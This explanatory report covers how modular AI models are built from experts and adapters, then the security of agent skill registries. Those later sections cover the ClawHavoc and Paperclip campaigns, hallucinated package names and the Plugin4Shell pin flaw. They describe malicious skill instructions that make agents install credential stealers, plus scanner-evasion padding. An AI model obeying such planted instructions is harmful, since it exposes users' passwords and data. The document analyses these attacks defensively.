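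It did so reliably in only one of 15 tests, at OLMoE's last layer, and the effect there was small (about 0.23 standard deviations). None of the statistics collected over a whole body of text, such as how often the router chooses an expert, predicted the harm in any of 60 tests.

Redundancy explains much of this. Removing the seven highest-weighted of the eight active experts from a single layer of OLMoE typically lowered the probability of the correct next token by less than 8% in the first ten layers. In the last layer, the drop was about 35%. *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (2026) likewise found that in six models the experts available to a token overlap, though adding another can still help.

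These results don't carry over directly to FlexOlmo, whose eight large experts learned from deliberately different data. Deleting the news expert from every layer did harm news writing, so that expert plainly matters to its subject. But that result measures an expert's effect on a whole test, and a log of one customs form doesn't record such an effect. To learn whether the tariff expert caused a wrong code, the company would have to rerun the request without it. Even then, the rerun would only compare the tariff expert with whichever expert took its place.

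Routing records are also coarse because they list only which experts were used. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) reports that different subjects use different neurons within the same expert, which these records can't show.

### Do experts keep their specialities under joint training?

An older method, *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024), also starts with separate training but then trains the combined model as a whole. Its developers trained three copies of Llama-2 7B, one each on mathematics, code and Wikipedia. They used the feedforward networks from these copies and the original model as four experts, averaged the attention layers, and continued training on all the data.

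Afterwards, an expert's label did not reliably indicate what the model used it for. The router often sent grade-school word problems to the code expert and the original Llama-2 expert, and used the mathematics expert more for harder competition problems. These choices depended heavily on load balancing, a training penalty that pushes the router to use all experts about equally. Without the penalty, the model relied heavily on the mathematics expert and hardly used the code expert. Adding it made the code expert dominant for both code and mathematics.

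Joint training seems to have changed the experts' knowledge less than it changed the routing. The average score was almost the same whether the experts were frozen during the joint stage (34.7) or not (34.6), both without load balancing. When the developers cut up the experts and built each new one from pieces of all four, the score dropped to 22.2. So joint training need not erase an expert's speciality, but the inputs the expert handles may no longer match its origin.

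Models trained jointly from the start have no such origins, and their experts mostly don't correspond to subjects:

- Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, found in three models that one small group of experts takes most of the routing whatever the subject.
- *RouterInterp* (2026) found that a typical expert responds to many unrelated narrow topics.
- *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) ran a pre-registered causal test on a model with 218 billion parameters and reports that the apparent modularity mostly dissolved.

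*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) provides some evidence to the contrary, reporting clear, causally tested roles for very small experts.

### What Ai2 changed in 2026

FlexOlmo's experts learn from raw text. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to the later stages of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions, call tools and refuse harmful requests. Its method, BAR, adds experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety to a finished 7-billion-parameter model.

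In BAR, freezing the shared layers no longer worked. A tool-use expert trained that way scored 20.3 on tool use, hardly better than an untrained model, because it couldn't learn the new tokens that mark a tool call. With the input and output layers unfrozen, it scored 46.4. Reinforcement learning, which the mathematics and code experts also go through, needed all the shared layers unfrozen. BAR then averages the experts' versions of the shared layers and trains a new router.

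The combined model averaged 49.1 across seven kinds of task. Retraining one model on all the data gave 50.5, and averaging whole models gave 36.9 at best. Experts can still be replaced. Swapping in a better code expert raised the coding score from 33.4 to 49.9 and changed no other category by more than two points.

But the separation is weaker than in FlexOlmo. The averaged attention layers contain some of what the mathematics and code experts learned, so deleting the mathematics expert's block would leave part of its training behind. Morrison and colleagues test adding and upgrading experts, but not whether deleting an expert also removes what it learned.

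BAR's routing records may also be less informative. BAR scores best when all five experts run on every token, so the list of active experts would always be the same and only their shares would vary. When the router was limited to three experts, the mathematics score fell from 56.2 to 19.5, below the starting model's 23.6. Apparently the router often leaves the mathematics expert out of its top three, even for mathematics.

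Ai2 and UC Berkeley have also built EMO, which, unlike FlexOlmo, trains its experts together, but makes all the tokens in a document draw on a shared pool of experts. According to The Decoder's *Researchers train AI model that hits near-full performance*, this leads groups of experts to specialise in subjects such as medicine or politics. Keeping only 32 of the 128 experts lowers performance by about one percentage point, so someone who needs only one subject can run a much smaller model. This doesn't help a data owner who wants to withdraw, because the groups form during training on pooled data and no expert belongs to any one contributor.

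## Switching adapters during a task instead of fusing them

An agent can keep its adapters as separate files and load one at a time. The freight company could use the letters adapter to read a Portuguese supplier's letter, then switch to the tariff adapter to choose a code. Because only one adapter is active at any moment, recording which one is in use is easier than recording FlexOlmo's separate shares for every token and layer.

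Kenneth Ge, an independent researcher, tested switching adapters during a task that needs two skills and compared it with several other ways of using the same adapters (*Agents unlock new capabilities through Switching LoRA Adapters as a Tool (SLAaaT)*, 2026).

### Two invented languages

Each task starts with data in YAML, a common text format. The agent translates the data into a second format, then writes a program to process it. In the ordinary version, the second format is JSON and the programming language is Python. Ge also invented Fauxjson and Fauxthon, which are JSON and Python with their symbols and keywords swapped in a cycle. For example, if `{` becomes `}`, `}` becomes `:`, and `:` becomes `{`, then `{"qty": 5}` turns into `}"qty"{ 5:`.

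Invented languages make a cleaner test than real skills, because the base model usually has some of a real skill already. Each task in an invented language also has a version in a real one. If a model passes the JSON version and fails the version in the invented Fauxjson, the task itself wasn't too hard. A program can generate the training data and check the answers, and the two adapters' training sets don't overlap.

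Ge trained one adapter on 20,000 Fauxjson translations and another on 20,000 Fauxthon exercises. Ge also trained a third, "fused" adapter of the same rank on both sets shuffled together. Unlike the merges in earlier sections, this adapter was not made by adding up finished adapters.

The base model was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and Ge ran it in these ways:

- with no adapter;
- with one adapter left on for the whole task;
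- with Arrow, an automatic router that picks adapters token by token;
- with a sub-agent, where the base model writes a prompt and hands part of the work to a specialist;
- with a fixed rule that switches adapters according to the extension of the file the agent is writing;
- with "autoswitch", a tool that the model calls to choose an adapter or return to the base model.

The autoswitch prompt included one short example. A task counted as passed only if the translated file was correct and the program worked on all ten inputs, nine of which the agent hadn't seen. Each pair of languages had 50 tasks.

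| Condition | JSON, Python | Fauxjson, Python | JSON, Fauxthon | Fauxjson, Fauxthon | Total of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 42 | 0 | 22 | 0 | 64 |
| Fauxjson adapter only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fauxthon adapter only | 19 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 30 |
| Fused adapter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Arrow | 41 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 43 |
| Sub-agent | 38 | 2 | 19 | 0 | 59 |
| File-extension rule | 45 | 18 | 30 | 8 | 101 |
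| Autoswitch | 45 | 37 | 30 | 4 | 116 |

Most of autoswitch's advantage over the base model comes from the tasks with Fauxjson and Python. On the tasks with JSON and Fauxthon, autoswitch passed 30 and the base model passed 22, a gap that could be chance. The base model's 22 passes are also odd, since it failed all 500 Fauxthon tests when it had to write the program in a single answer. Perhaps an agent with 20 turns can work out some of the language from error messages, but Ge doesn't explain the difference.

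On the tasks with both invented languages, 8 passes and 4 passes are too few to rank the two switching methods. If success on the two halves were independent, autoswitch should have passed about

$$50 \times \frac{37}{50} \times \frac{30}{50} \approx 22$$

of them. The same sum for the file-extension rule gives 11, close to its actual 8. The model therefore seems to have switched badly when it needed both adapters.

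### The case for fusion and the case against it

Ge also tested each skill alone, without the agent's tools, and the fused adapter did best. It translated 44 of 50 files into Fauxjson correctly, compared with 23 for the Fauxjson adapter. Its Fauxthon programs passed 360 of 500 tests, compared with 290 for the Fauxthon adapter's programs. Training on both sets gave the fused adapter twice as many steps, which may have helped.

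Yet the fused model failed all 200 full tasks. Ge infers from the logs that it had forgotten ordinary Python and JSON, and that its Fauxthon was grammatical but did the wrong thing. On HumanEval+, a set of Python problems, the fused model scored only 3.7% and the Fauxthon adapter scored 7.3%. Autoswitch, Arrow and the sub-agent scored close to the base model on this and three other tests of general ability.

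The drop on HumanEval+ is partly due to the experiment's design. Fauxthon uses Python's words with their meanings swapped, so a model trained to write it will tend to get Python wrong. A tariff adapter doesn't conflict with the base model's existing skills in this way. Ge used one base model, one training run and one attempt per task.

In *WeAct*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison with realistic skills. They trained separate adapters for planning, searching and writing on Qwen3-32B, and tested the agent on eight sets of research questions. In one version the adapters run in a fixed order, and in the other the model chooses which one to use. The last two columns of the table show the change from the base model's scores in general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) and Python programming (HumanEval).

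| Method | Average on research questions (%) | MMLU-Pro (relative change, %) | HumanEval (relative change, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 42.8 | −20.0 | −6.9 |
| One adapter trained on all three skills | 38.7 | −1.2 | −5.4 |
| Merge by DARE with TIES | 35.4 | −0.6 | −1.3 |
| Switching in a fixed order | 45.5 | +1.6 | −2.7 |
| Switching by the model's choice | 43.2 | +1.2 | 0.0 |

The adapter trained on all three skills, which is the closest match to Ge's fused adapter, lost only about 5% on HumanEval. This supports the suspicion that the invented languages caused much of the collapse in Ge's test. Merging preserved general ability about as well as switching, but it did much worse on the research questions. The standard errors on these averages are about 1.1 points, so switching clearly beat merging, but its lead over full fine-tuning is less certain.

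Compressing the merges to rank 64 put them at a disadvantage, because the three adapters' ranks add up to 128. But a plain sum without compression also predicted each skill's reference text less well than the matching adapter alone.

### What the log records

The program that runs the agent, often called the harness, switches the adapters. In WeAct, the model calls `load_lora` with an adapter's name to load it and `offload_lora` to release it. The harness replies with a message that includes an `active_lora` field, and both the call and the reply go into the log. Every token until the next switch comes from the base model plus the one loaded adapter.

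The reply to a call to switch adapters is better evidence of which adapter is active than the call itself, because a failed or rejected call leaves the previous adapter active. A log that kept only the model's requests could therefore show the wrong adapter.

An adapter's name also doesn't identify its version. Shi, Yin and colleagues later replaced their writing adapter with a retrained one. If a replacement keeps the old name, log entries from before and after the change look the same, so the harness should record the adapter's hash as well.

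An adapter's name also isn't enough to tell what it did. In Ge's tests, autoswitch used the Fauxjson adapter to write the Python programs, a policy Ge hadn't thought of. It got 37 passes, against 18 for the file-extension rule. Someone who knew only which adapters were installed would have guessed that the base model wrote the Python, and could have learned otherwise only from the log.

Adding an adapter can change an agent's behaviour even if every existing file stays the same, because the model may start calling the new adapter for old tasks. Shi, Yin and colleagues therefore planned two checks when they added a code adapter. They compared the hashes of the base model and the old adapters before and after the addition, and they counted how often the agent called the new adapter on tasks that needed no computation. The agent called it on 2 of 80 such tasks.

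### What one adapter leaves for the next

WeAct's researchers describe each step of the agent as

$$a_t \sim \pi_{z_t}(\cdot \mid h_t),$$

which means that the model with adapter $z_t$ active produces the output $a_t$ after reading the history $h_t$. The log gives $z_t$ for every step. But $h_t$ contains what the earlier adapters wrote, and the new adapter works from it.

Suppose the letters adapter translates "porcelain tiles" as "stone tiles". The company's agent then switches to the tariff adapter, which correctly picks the code for stone tiles. The log shows that the tariff adapter was active when the agent entered the wrong code, although the mistake came from the letters adapter. (A later section deals with assigning blame from logs.)

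In some systems, two adapters each write part of a single tool call. *LRAgent* (2026) describes an agent in which a planning adapter selects the tool, an action adapter fills in its inputs, and a third adapter decides whether the answer is good enough. All three work on the same growing text.

Adapters can also influence each other through the KV cache, which doesn't appear in text logs. The cache stores intermediate results for text the model has already processed, so that it needn't process the text again. These results depend on the weights, so an adapter that reused another adapter's cache would be influenced by how the other adapter had processed the text, as well as by the text itself. WeAct therefore rebuilds the cache after every switch.

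vLLM, a widely used program for running models, keeps the caches of different adapters apart by default. According to *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025), it includes an internal adapter ID in the hash that identifies each cached block. Updating an adapter during a session raises the same problem, since its name may stay the same while its weights change. *LiveLoRA* (2026) proposes a way to convert the cache to the new version, and mentions another system that labels cache entries by version and discards old ones.

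In WeAct and autoswitch, the active adapter has control until the next switch. Adaptive Minds, described in the first section, instead calls adapters as named tools. The base model keeps control, and each adapter receives only its sub-question. Less information therefore passes from one adapter to the next, and a reviewer can read all of it in the record.

Keeping the base model in control also has some benefit for the answers. On a set of difficult science questions, Shekar and Krishnan found that sending each question directly to one adapter cut accuracy from 33.8% to 13.1%, mainly because the adapter's long answers didn't fit the required format. When the base model consulted adapters and wrote the final answer itself, accuracy was 32.5% on the 80 questions they tried. But limiting what the base model passes to a specialist can leave out information the specialist needs. Ge's sub-agents,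 which worked from a written prompt, passed fewer tasks than the base model alone, and their median failed attempt used about 46 times as many tokens as autoswitch's.

Adaptive Minds chose adapters almost perfectly, but this also depended on its 60 test queries containing obvious hints about their subject. When questions called for SPARQL, a database query language, but were written in ordinary English, the system chose the matching adapter only 23% of the time. When requests needed a function call but didn't say so, it did so only 1% of the time. The base model usually answered instead. The freight company's tariff adapter could likewise go unused if a customer describes the goods without mentioning tariffs.

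### Systems that load adapters on demand

One such system, IBM's *Granite Switch* (2026), packages a base model with 12 separately trained adapters, which stay distinct inside the package. IBM published a preview in May 2026 with a file that documents which adapters it includes and how IBM configured them. IBM says users can add their own adapters and replace existing ones without retraining.

The adapters are activated LoRAs. *Activated LoRA* (2025) explains that such an adapter changes how the model processes text only from the point where the agent switches it on. It can therefore reuse the base model's cache of the earlier text, so switching takes little compute. IBM Research's *Building AI more like software* presents the adapters as functions that a program calls for narrow jobs.

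### Turning written skills into weights

The freight company's skill for filling in forms is text, and the model has to read it again at each step. In *LatentSkill* (2026), a separate network called the compiler reads such a text once and converts it into a rank-8 adapter for the base model, Qwen3-8B. The researchers first trained the compiler on about 171,000 public skill documents, by having the model with the adapter reproduce or complete documents that it couldn't see. They then trained the compiler on records of a stronger model carrying out tasks.

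On ALFWorld, a text-based household game, the compiled skills succeeded in 74.3% of episodes in familiar settings and 69.4% in new ones. With the same skills placed in the prompt instead, the success rates were 52.9% and 56.0%, and the agent used nearly three times as many input tokens. The compiler had trained on these particular skills, so this test favours it. On WebShop, a shopping task whose records the researchers left out of training, the compiled skill scored 23.9, compared with 6.7 for the skill in the prompt.

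Combining compiled skills is awkward because they are so alike. Adapters for different ALFWorld skills have an average cosine similarity of about 0.98, whereas the usual argument for merging assumes that it is near zero. Suppose the skill for examining objects consists of a general part $g$ and a special part $l$, and the skill for picking things up consists of $g$ and $p$. Adding the two adapters gives

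$$(g + l) + (g + p) = 2g + l + p,$$

which counts the general part twice. Too strong a change is harmful here. Raising a single skill's strength to 1.2 times normal cut success to 22.9% in familiar settings and 8.2% in new ones, well below the model with no skill at all.

The researchers' answer is to split the skills before compiling them and add each component once, giving $g + l + p$. They tested this on the 31 episodes that involve examining an object:

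| Method | Familiar settings | New settings |
|---|---|---|
| Examining skill alone | 8 of 13 | 13 of 18 |
| Adding the two adapters | 9 of 13 | 11 of 18 |
| Combining the texts, then compiling | 8 of 13 | 11 of 18 |
| Merging by component | 11 of 13 | 14 of 18 |

Merging by component solved every episode that the examining skill had solved alone, plus four more. The idea makes sense, but this result is weak evidence for it, because four differences would all favour the same method about one time in eight even if the two were equally good.

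A reviewer also can't read a skill once it has been compiled. Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026), in *From LoRA to Language*, tried to recover the text from LatentSkill's adapters. For all 37 test skills, they correctly identified the source document among 237 candidates using only the adapter's weights. Recovering the instructions was harder. They attached each adapter to its base model and trained a second small adapter to make the combination write out the skill. The output contained 39% to 44% of the key instructions, and about 39% of the output had no support in the original.

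The method recovered only 1% to 2% of the instructions from adapters that were trained on the behaviour a skill produces but not to reproduce its text. Swadha and colleagues consider such adapters more common in practice. To study them, they had an agent run the model with and without the adapter and describe the differences. When they hid an arbitrary rule in an adapter, such as checking the inventory just before the winning move, the agent stated the rule correctly in 10 of 12 sessions.

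*LatentSkill* cites as an advantage that the skill's text no longer appears in the prompt, where an attacker might extract it. But because a skill can be partly recovered from the weights, Swadha and colleagues warn that publishing only the weights doesn't keep it private. To let reviewers check a compiled skill, a company should keep the original text and the exact version of the compiler. Reviewers can then compile the text again and compare the result with the adapter in use.

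## Skill registries: the ClawHub campaign and the question of who published a module

A reviewer can read a skill that is kept as text, but reading it doesn't establish who wrote it. In January 2026, attackers began to fill ClawHub, the official skill registry for the OpenClaw agent, with malicious skills. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that runs on its user's computer, and people connect it to their email, calendars and messages. A skill has the same access as the agent, so a stranger who got a skill installed could reach all of this.

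### What happened on ClawHub

To publish on ClawHub, a person needed only a GitHub account at least one week old, according to *ClawHavoc*, an analysis by the CERT of the Chinese security company Antiy. Bhardwaj (2026) notes in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* that publishers didn't have to sign a skill, declare what it would access or wait for a review.

The first malicious skill appeared on January 27. Attackers had published 28 by January 29, according to OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026), and a much larger wave followed between January 31 and February 2. One account published 354 skills, many of them copies of each other with a few random characters added to the name, including 28 copies of an "auto-updater".

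Nearly all of the malicious skills had long, professional-looking documentation that said the user had to install another program for the skill to work. That program stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Most of the skills were presented as trading tools, YouTube utilities or office software. Another 29 had names that imitated ClawHub's.

OpenSourceMalware's researchers found their first malicious skill within minutes, and many such skills had the harmful instruction in the opening paragraph. Oren Yomtov of the security company Koi audited every skill on the registry with his own OpenClaw assistant and checked each finding himself. Koi disclosed the campaign on February 1 and named it ClawHavoc.

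According to a security advisory on February 3, the maintainers had removed the malicious skills by hand, but OpenSourceMalware found most of them still in the project's public GitHub repository at about that time. On February 5, Antiy found 60 packages from one account still available on ClawHub. They had been downloaded 14,285 times in total. OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, added a way to report skills, and the registry now hides any skill that three users have reported.

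Hashes would not have helped anyone here. Each user received exactly the file that its publisher had released.

### Why the counts differ

Three figures for the number of malicious skills circulate widely.

| Date (2026) | Source | Malicious | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1 | Koi | 341 | All 2,857 skills then on ClawHub; 335 of the 341 came from one campaign |
| February 5 | Antiy CERT | 1,184 | Packages in ClawHub's historical repository, including ones already removed |
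| February 16 | Koi | 824 | Koi's running total, after the registry had grown to over 10,700 skills |

Both of Koi's figures come from its *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious ClawedBot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026), which the company updated in mid-February. The largest of the three figures Bhardwaj lists is 11 days older than the 824, so their ascending order is not chronological, though a reader could easily take it for the growth of one campaign.

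Antiy's total is larger because it includes everything that had ever been on the registry. Antiy may also have counted several versions of one skill separately. It attributes 677 packages to the account that OpenSourceMalware credits with 354 skills, and 390 to an account that doesn't appear in OpenSourceMalware's list. Together these two accounts published 90% of the packages in Antiy's total.

The number of malicious skills more than doubled between Koi's two counts, but their share fell from 12% to under 8%. This comparison is rough because the running total includes some skills that ClawHub had removed, which were probably no longer among the 10,700.

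Other published shares are harder to reconcile. *SkillLite* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cisco put the campaign at over 800 skills, roughly 20% of the registry. If 824 skills were 20% of the registry, it would have held about 4,100 skills, which is close to its size in early February. Cisco probably divided a later count of malicious skills by an earlier count of all skills.

Snyk's *ToxicSkills* reports critical security issues in 534 of 3,984 ClawHub skills, but human reviewers confirmed only 76 as malicious, or 1.9% of the total. A skill can have a serious flaw without being malicious, because its author may have been careless.

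Koi, Antiy and Snyk all sell security products, and Koi's report promotes its own skill scanner, so they have a reason to report high counts. But Koi published the names of all 341 skills, so anyone could check them, and OpenSourceMalware's own list from the same days has 386.

### Running the skills to see what they do

University researchers got a much lower rate on other registries. For their study, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, proceeded in four steps:

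1. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two registries that index skills from public GitHub repositories. They did not include ClawHub.
2. They searched the scripts and instructions for 14 suspicious patterns, such as reading stored passwords or sending data to outside servers. A language model helped with the instructions. This produced 4,287 candidates.
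3. They ran every candidate several times in an isolated environment, with fake passwords and keys planted as bait, and recorded its network traffic and file access. Of these, 762 did something suspicious.
4. Two researchers independently reviewed the 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious.

The 157 malicious skills made up 0.16% of the collection. Of these, 115 (73.2%) had functions that a reader could not have inferred from the public description. The most common such function was connecting to a server that the documentation didn't mention. A single actor, who used a template to imitate well-known brands, was responsible for 54.1% of the malicious skills. The registries removed all 157 after Liu and colleagues reported them.

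Liu and colleagues call their count a lower bound, and the true number may be much higher. Each run lasted at most 60 seconds. When they examined a tenth of the unconfirmed candidates by hand, 1.9% were attacks that the test had missed because they needed more than one session. The same share of all the unconfirmed candidates would add about 80 malicious skills and raise the rate to 0.24%. Another 93.2% contained triggers that had not gone off within the time limit. If all those triggers were harmful, the rate would be about 4%. The researchers also never ran the 94,093 skills that matched none of the patterns.

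Koi's first count gives a rate of malicious skills about 75 times as high as Liu and colleagues' 0.16%. Most of this gap comes from one campaign. Without the 335 ClawHavoc skills, Koi would have found six malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24%. Liu and colleagues also used a stricter test than Koi, and their data date from January, when the large wave of malicious skills on ClawHub had hardly begun.

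So malicious skills seem to have been rare where nobody was uploading them in bulk. A low rate is little reassurance to someone choosing a registry, because a single account changed ClawHub's rate within three days. Neither rate measures a user's chance of installing a malicious skill, which depends on how often people download each one.

### Why instructions are harder to judge than code

Liu and colleagues found 632 flaws in the 157 skills. Of these, 84.2% were in the written instructions in SKILL.md and 8.5% were in executable code.

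A conventional scanner searches a file for known harmful code. A ClawHavoc skill often contained none, since it only told the reader to download a program from elsewhere. VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service, wrote of one such skill that "the malware is the workflow". If the instructions point to an outside page, the attacker can also change that page later without editing the skill.

Whether an instruction is harmful often depends on what the skill is for. The freight company's skill for customs forms might properly send a finished form to the customs office, but the same instruction with a different address would steal the company's trade data. Ou and colleagues give the example of network access and running commands, which are normal for a skill that installs software on servers but not for one that processes documents. A reviewer therefore has to compare the skill's behaviour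 with its purpose, which is usually stated in a description written by the publisher, who may be the attacker.

The evidence may also be in several places. One file might tell the agent to collect settings "for diagnostics" and another might name the server that receives diagnostics. Neither instruction is alarming by itself. An instruction can also be phrased in many ways in English, so a search for fixed phrases misses most of them.

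Many newer scanners use language models, which can read for meaning. Ou and colleagues' SkillLite first extracts suspicious passages with fixed rules, then has a small model infer the skill's purpose and judge whether the passages fit it. They report F1 scores, which combine missed attacks and false alarms into one number, where 1 is perfect. SkillLite scored 0.905 and 0.966 on two collections of test skills, but only 0.807 on a collection that included the malicious skills Liu and colleagues had found in real registries. That was still higher than the scores of the other scanners they compared.

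### Look-alikes on skills.sh

The next large case involved an impostor with a good reputation. In July 2026, someone copied the skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and offered them on skills.sh, a registry run by the cloud company Vercel. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* gives the sequence:

- On July 2, the attacker created a GitHub organisation with nearly the same name as Paperclip's and copied the whole project into it.
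- By July 5, skills.sh was recording installs. The skill files were still unaltered copies of the real ones.
- On July 11, the attacker added setup instructions that made agents download and run a program for stealing passwords and access keys. The skills were already on the registry's list of trending skills that day.
- On August 2, Vercel and GitHub removed everything within 12 hours of Zenity's report.

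By then the registry's counters showed more than 1.7 million installs across the family of skills. Zenity Labs reached that total by adding up the figures for several related skills, and the counters don't measure unique users, so the total is not a count of victims. Zenity sells security for AI agents, but it says it doesn't know how many people the attack affected.

Before July 11, the look-alike's copied files would have passed any review of their content. Checking the publisher could have exposed the impostor from the first day, when the files were still identical to the genuine version.

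Even after the change, the main skill files described legitimate tasks. The harmful instruction was in a secondary document that agents opened only when they needed to install Paperclip, so someone who read only SKILL.md would have missed it.

The same attacker tried twice to publish malicious packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python software. Security researchers caught the first in under two hours and the second within an hour, but the malicious skills stayed up for three weeks. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* adds that Zenity found hundreds of empty package names that someone had apparently reserved for future attacks.

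### Names without owners, and owners who change

An attacker can sometimes reach agents without imitating anyone, by registering a package name that skills already use but nobody owns. *Agent Skills Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, from the security company Aikido, traces a skill that told agents to run `react-codeshift`, a package that did not exist. A language model had apparently invented the name, and the instruction had spread to 237 repositories, almost all of them direct copies of one original. An Aikido researcher registered the name before an attacker could. The package then had between one and four downloads on most days, which Aikido interprets as real agents following the instruction.

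Here the skill's publisher was genuine and probably meant no harm. But anyone who claimed the missing name could have run code on those users' machines without changing the skill or appearing as its publisher.

Tools within a single agent can also have confusingly similar names. *Package Security Problems for AI Agents* (2026) describes how an agent might select a malicious tool called `report` instead of the legitimate `report_finance` the user wanted, and so send private data to the malicious tool.

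An account takeover makes a skill's publisher harder to identify than any of these do. If an attacker gains control of the original maintainer's account, the skill keeps its name, listed publisher and download history. A user who checks the name letter by letter finds nothing wrong, because the account is the right one and only the person using it has changed.

### Tool servers with no known owner

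It is often unclear whether a tool server has a known publisher. For its report *Plug and Pray*, the security company Ox Security analysed 542,207 software components between July and October 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Ox found a source owner for 70% of tool servers, compared with 93% of packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript software. Ox also found that 67% of the tool servers ran on the publisher's own machines, where nobody else can check what code is running.

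The article doesn't specify which servers these percentages cover. It also gives a figure of 82% for servers that were malicious in the first version Ox saw, which can hardly apply to all tool servers and presumably covers only those Ox had flagged as suspicious. If the 70% also covers only suspicious servers, ordinary ones may well have known owners more often.

An identifiable owner may also be unverified. Island's *Your AI Can Be Given Secret Instructions in Plain English* examines packages for running tool servers and reports that 92% of those with an identifiable owner did not match an organisation that GitHub had verified. Island, which sells security products, admits that this is a weak test, because GitHub's mark only confirms that the organisation controls a certain web domain.

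Catalogues of tool servers have often been as open as ClawHub was. OX Security reports that nine of 11 catalogues accepted a malicious server without review, and that only GitHub's managed registry blocked it.

### What has changed, and what verification would do

ClawHub's operators responded mainly by checking content. Since February 2026, the registry has sent each new skill to VirusTotal, as OpenClaw announced. The registry packs the skill into a single file and computes its hash. If VirusTotal has no verdict for that hash, a language model analyses the whole package. ClawHub approves skills that pass, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. It rescans every active skill daily. OpenClaw warns that carefully worded instructions may get past the scans.

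Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May. Two of them used almost the same false prerequisite as ClawHavoc, more than three months after Koi had described it. In another, the attacker had padded a file with 22 megabytes of meaningless text so that scanners with a size limit would skip it. Researchers at another company had disclosed that skill in March, but it was still available in mid-May. After Unit 42 reported the five skills, ClawHub deleted them and banned the accounts. On June 1, it announced additional screening with NVIDIA.

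Five is a small number for a registry that had nearly 50,000 skills by April, according to Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026). But Unit 42 gives no rate, and these are only the ones it noticed. (Palo Alto Networks lists a Koi product among its own, so the two companies' findings don't come from fully independent sellers.)

The checks on publishers have changed less. A publisher's GitHub account must now be at least 14 days old, up from seven, according to *ClawHub* in the unofficial guide ClawDocs. This makes an attacker wait another week but doesn't identify who published a module.

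Older registries were slow to strengthen their checks on who published a package. SecureWorld's *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain* says that npm did not require a second login step for its top packages until 2022. In 2025, npm added trusted publishing, which lets the registry confirm that a package came from a particular automated process instead of relying on a long-lived password.

Checking each publisher's legal identity would probably have made ClawHavoc much smaller. The attackers depended on free accounts, and few criminals would upload hundreds of password stealers under their own names. They could have used stolen identities, but these cost more than a free account. Limiting how many skills a new account could publish per day would also have worked, with less trouble for honest publishers.

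Verification might not have stopped the Paperclip look-alike, however. The attacker had registered a matching web domain, so a check like GitHub's, which confirms only control of a domain, could have given the impostor a genuine verification mark. The attacker also published a second Python package to PyPI through a form of trusted publishing. PyPI could correctly confirm which repository had published the package, but that repository belonged to the attacker.

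Such a mark is useful only to someone who already knows which publisher to expect. The freight company could record the vendor's account when it first installs the customs skill, after confirming the account on the vendor's own website, and refuse a skill of the same name from any other account. This check would have exposed the Paperclip copy. It would not detect a takeover of the vendor's account, and a verification mark could then falsely reassure the company. Skill registries have good reason to copy npm's rule requiring a second login step, because it makes takeovers harder.

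Publisher verification would not have caught the reference to `react-codeshift`, because the package did not exist and so had no publisher. A registry could catch this kind of mistake by checking that every package a skill mentions exists and has a known owner.

A publisher can also cheat users without hiding its identity. One of the skills that Unit 42 found gave financial advice and always recommended products through links that earned its publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommended products at any time from an outside server. If a registered company offered the same skill, verifying its identity would tell users whom to complain to but would not prevent the cheating.

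## Plugin4Shell: when the reviewed version is not the version that runs

The freight company can check the vendor's account to learn who published its customs skill, but that doesn't show whether the copy in use is the one a reviewer approved. A pin is supposed to ensure that it is. On September 17, 2026, the security company AIR disclosed that four widely used coding agents installed pinned plugins without checking that they had received the pinned version. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. AIR's researchers, Or Nevo, Dor Granat and Niv Hoffman, called the flaw Plugin4Shell.

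### The missing comparison

Publishers usually keep a plugin in a Git repository, which stores a project's history as a series of snapshots called commits. Git names each commit with a 40-character hash calculated from its content. A plugin marketplace is a catalogue whose entry for a plugin can include the hash of the commit that reviewers approved. Pinning the plugin to that commit should make the agent install only that commit, even if the publisher later changes the repository. GitHub's documentation describes Copilot's pinned installs as immune to such changes, according to Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026).

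Unlike a release tag, a hash can't move to different content, but this only helps if someone calculates the hash of what arrived. The four agents requested the pinned commit and never compared the result with the pin, so someone who controlled the plugin's repository could supply different code and the agent would still report a clean install at the pinned commit. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a one-line fix that checks which commit is on the disk after the plugin is fetched and stops unless it matches the pin.

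The line has to go into the agent because the agent puts the files on the user's computer. AIR says no marketplace can guarantee the protection on its own. According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched*, AIR also says customers of its own marketplace and filter were not affected. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the filter makes the comparison on the customer's side.

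Automatic updates greatly widened the exposure, which would otherwise have been concentrated at installation. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, and every update repeated the unchecked step. When a marketplace approved a new version and changed the pin, the substitute code could reach people who had installed the plugin months earlier and done nothing since, even if they had chosen a reviewed plugin from an honest marketplace.

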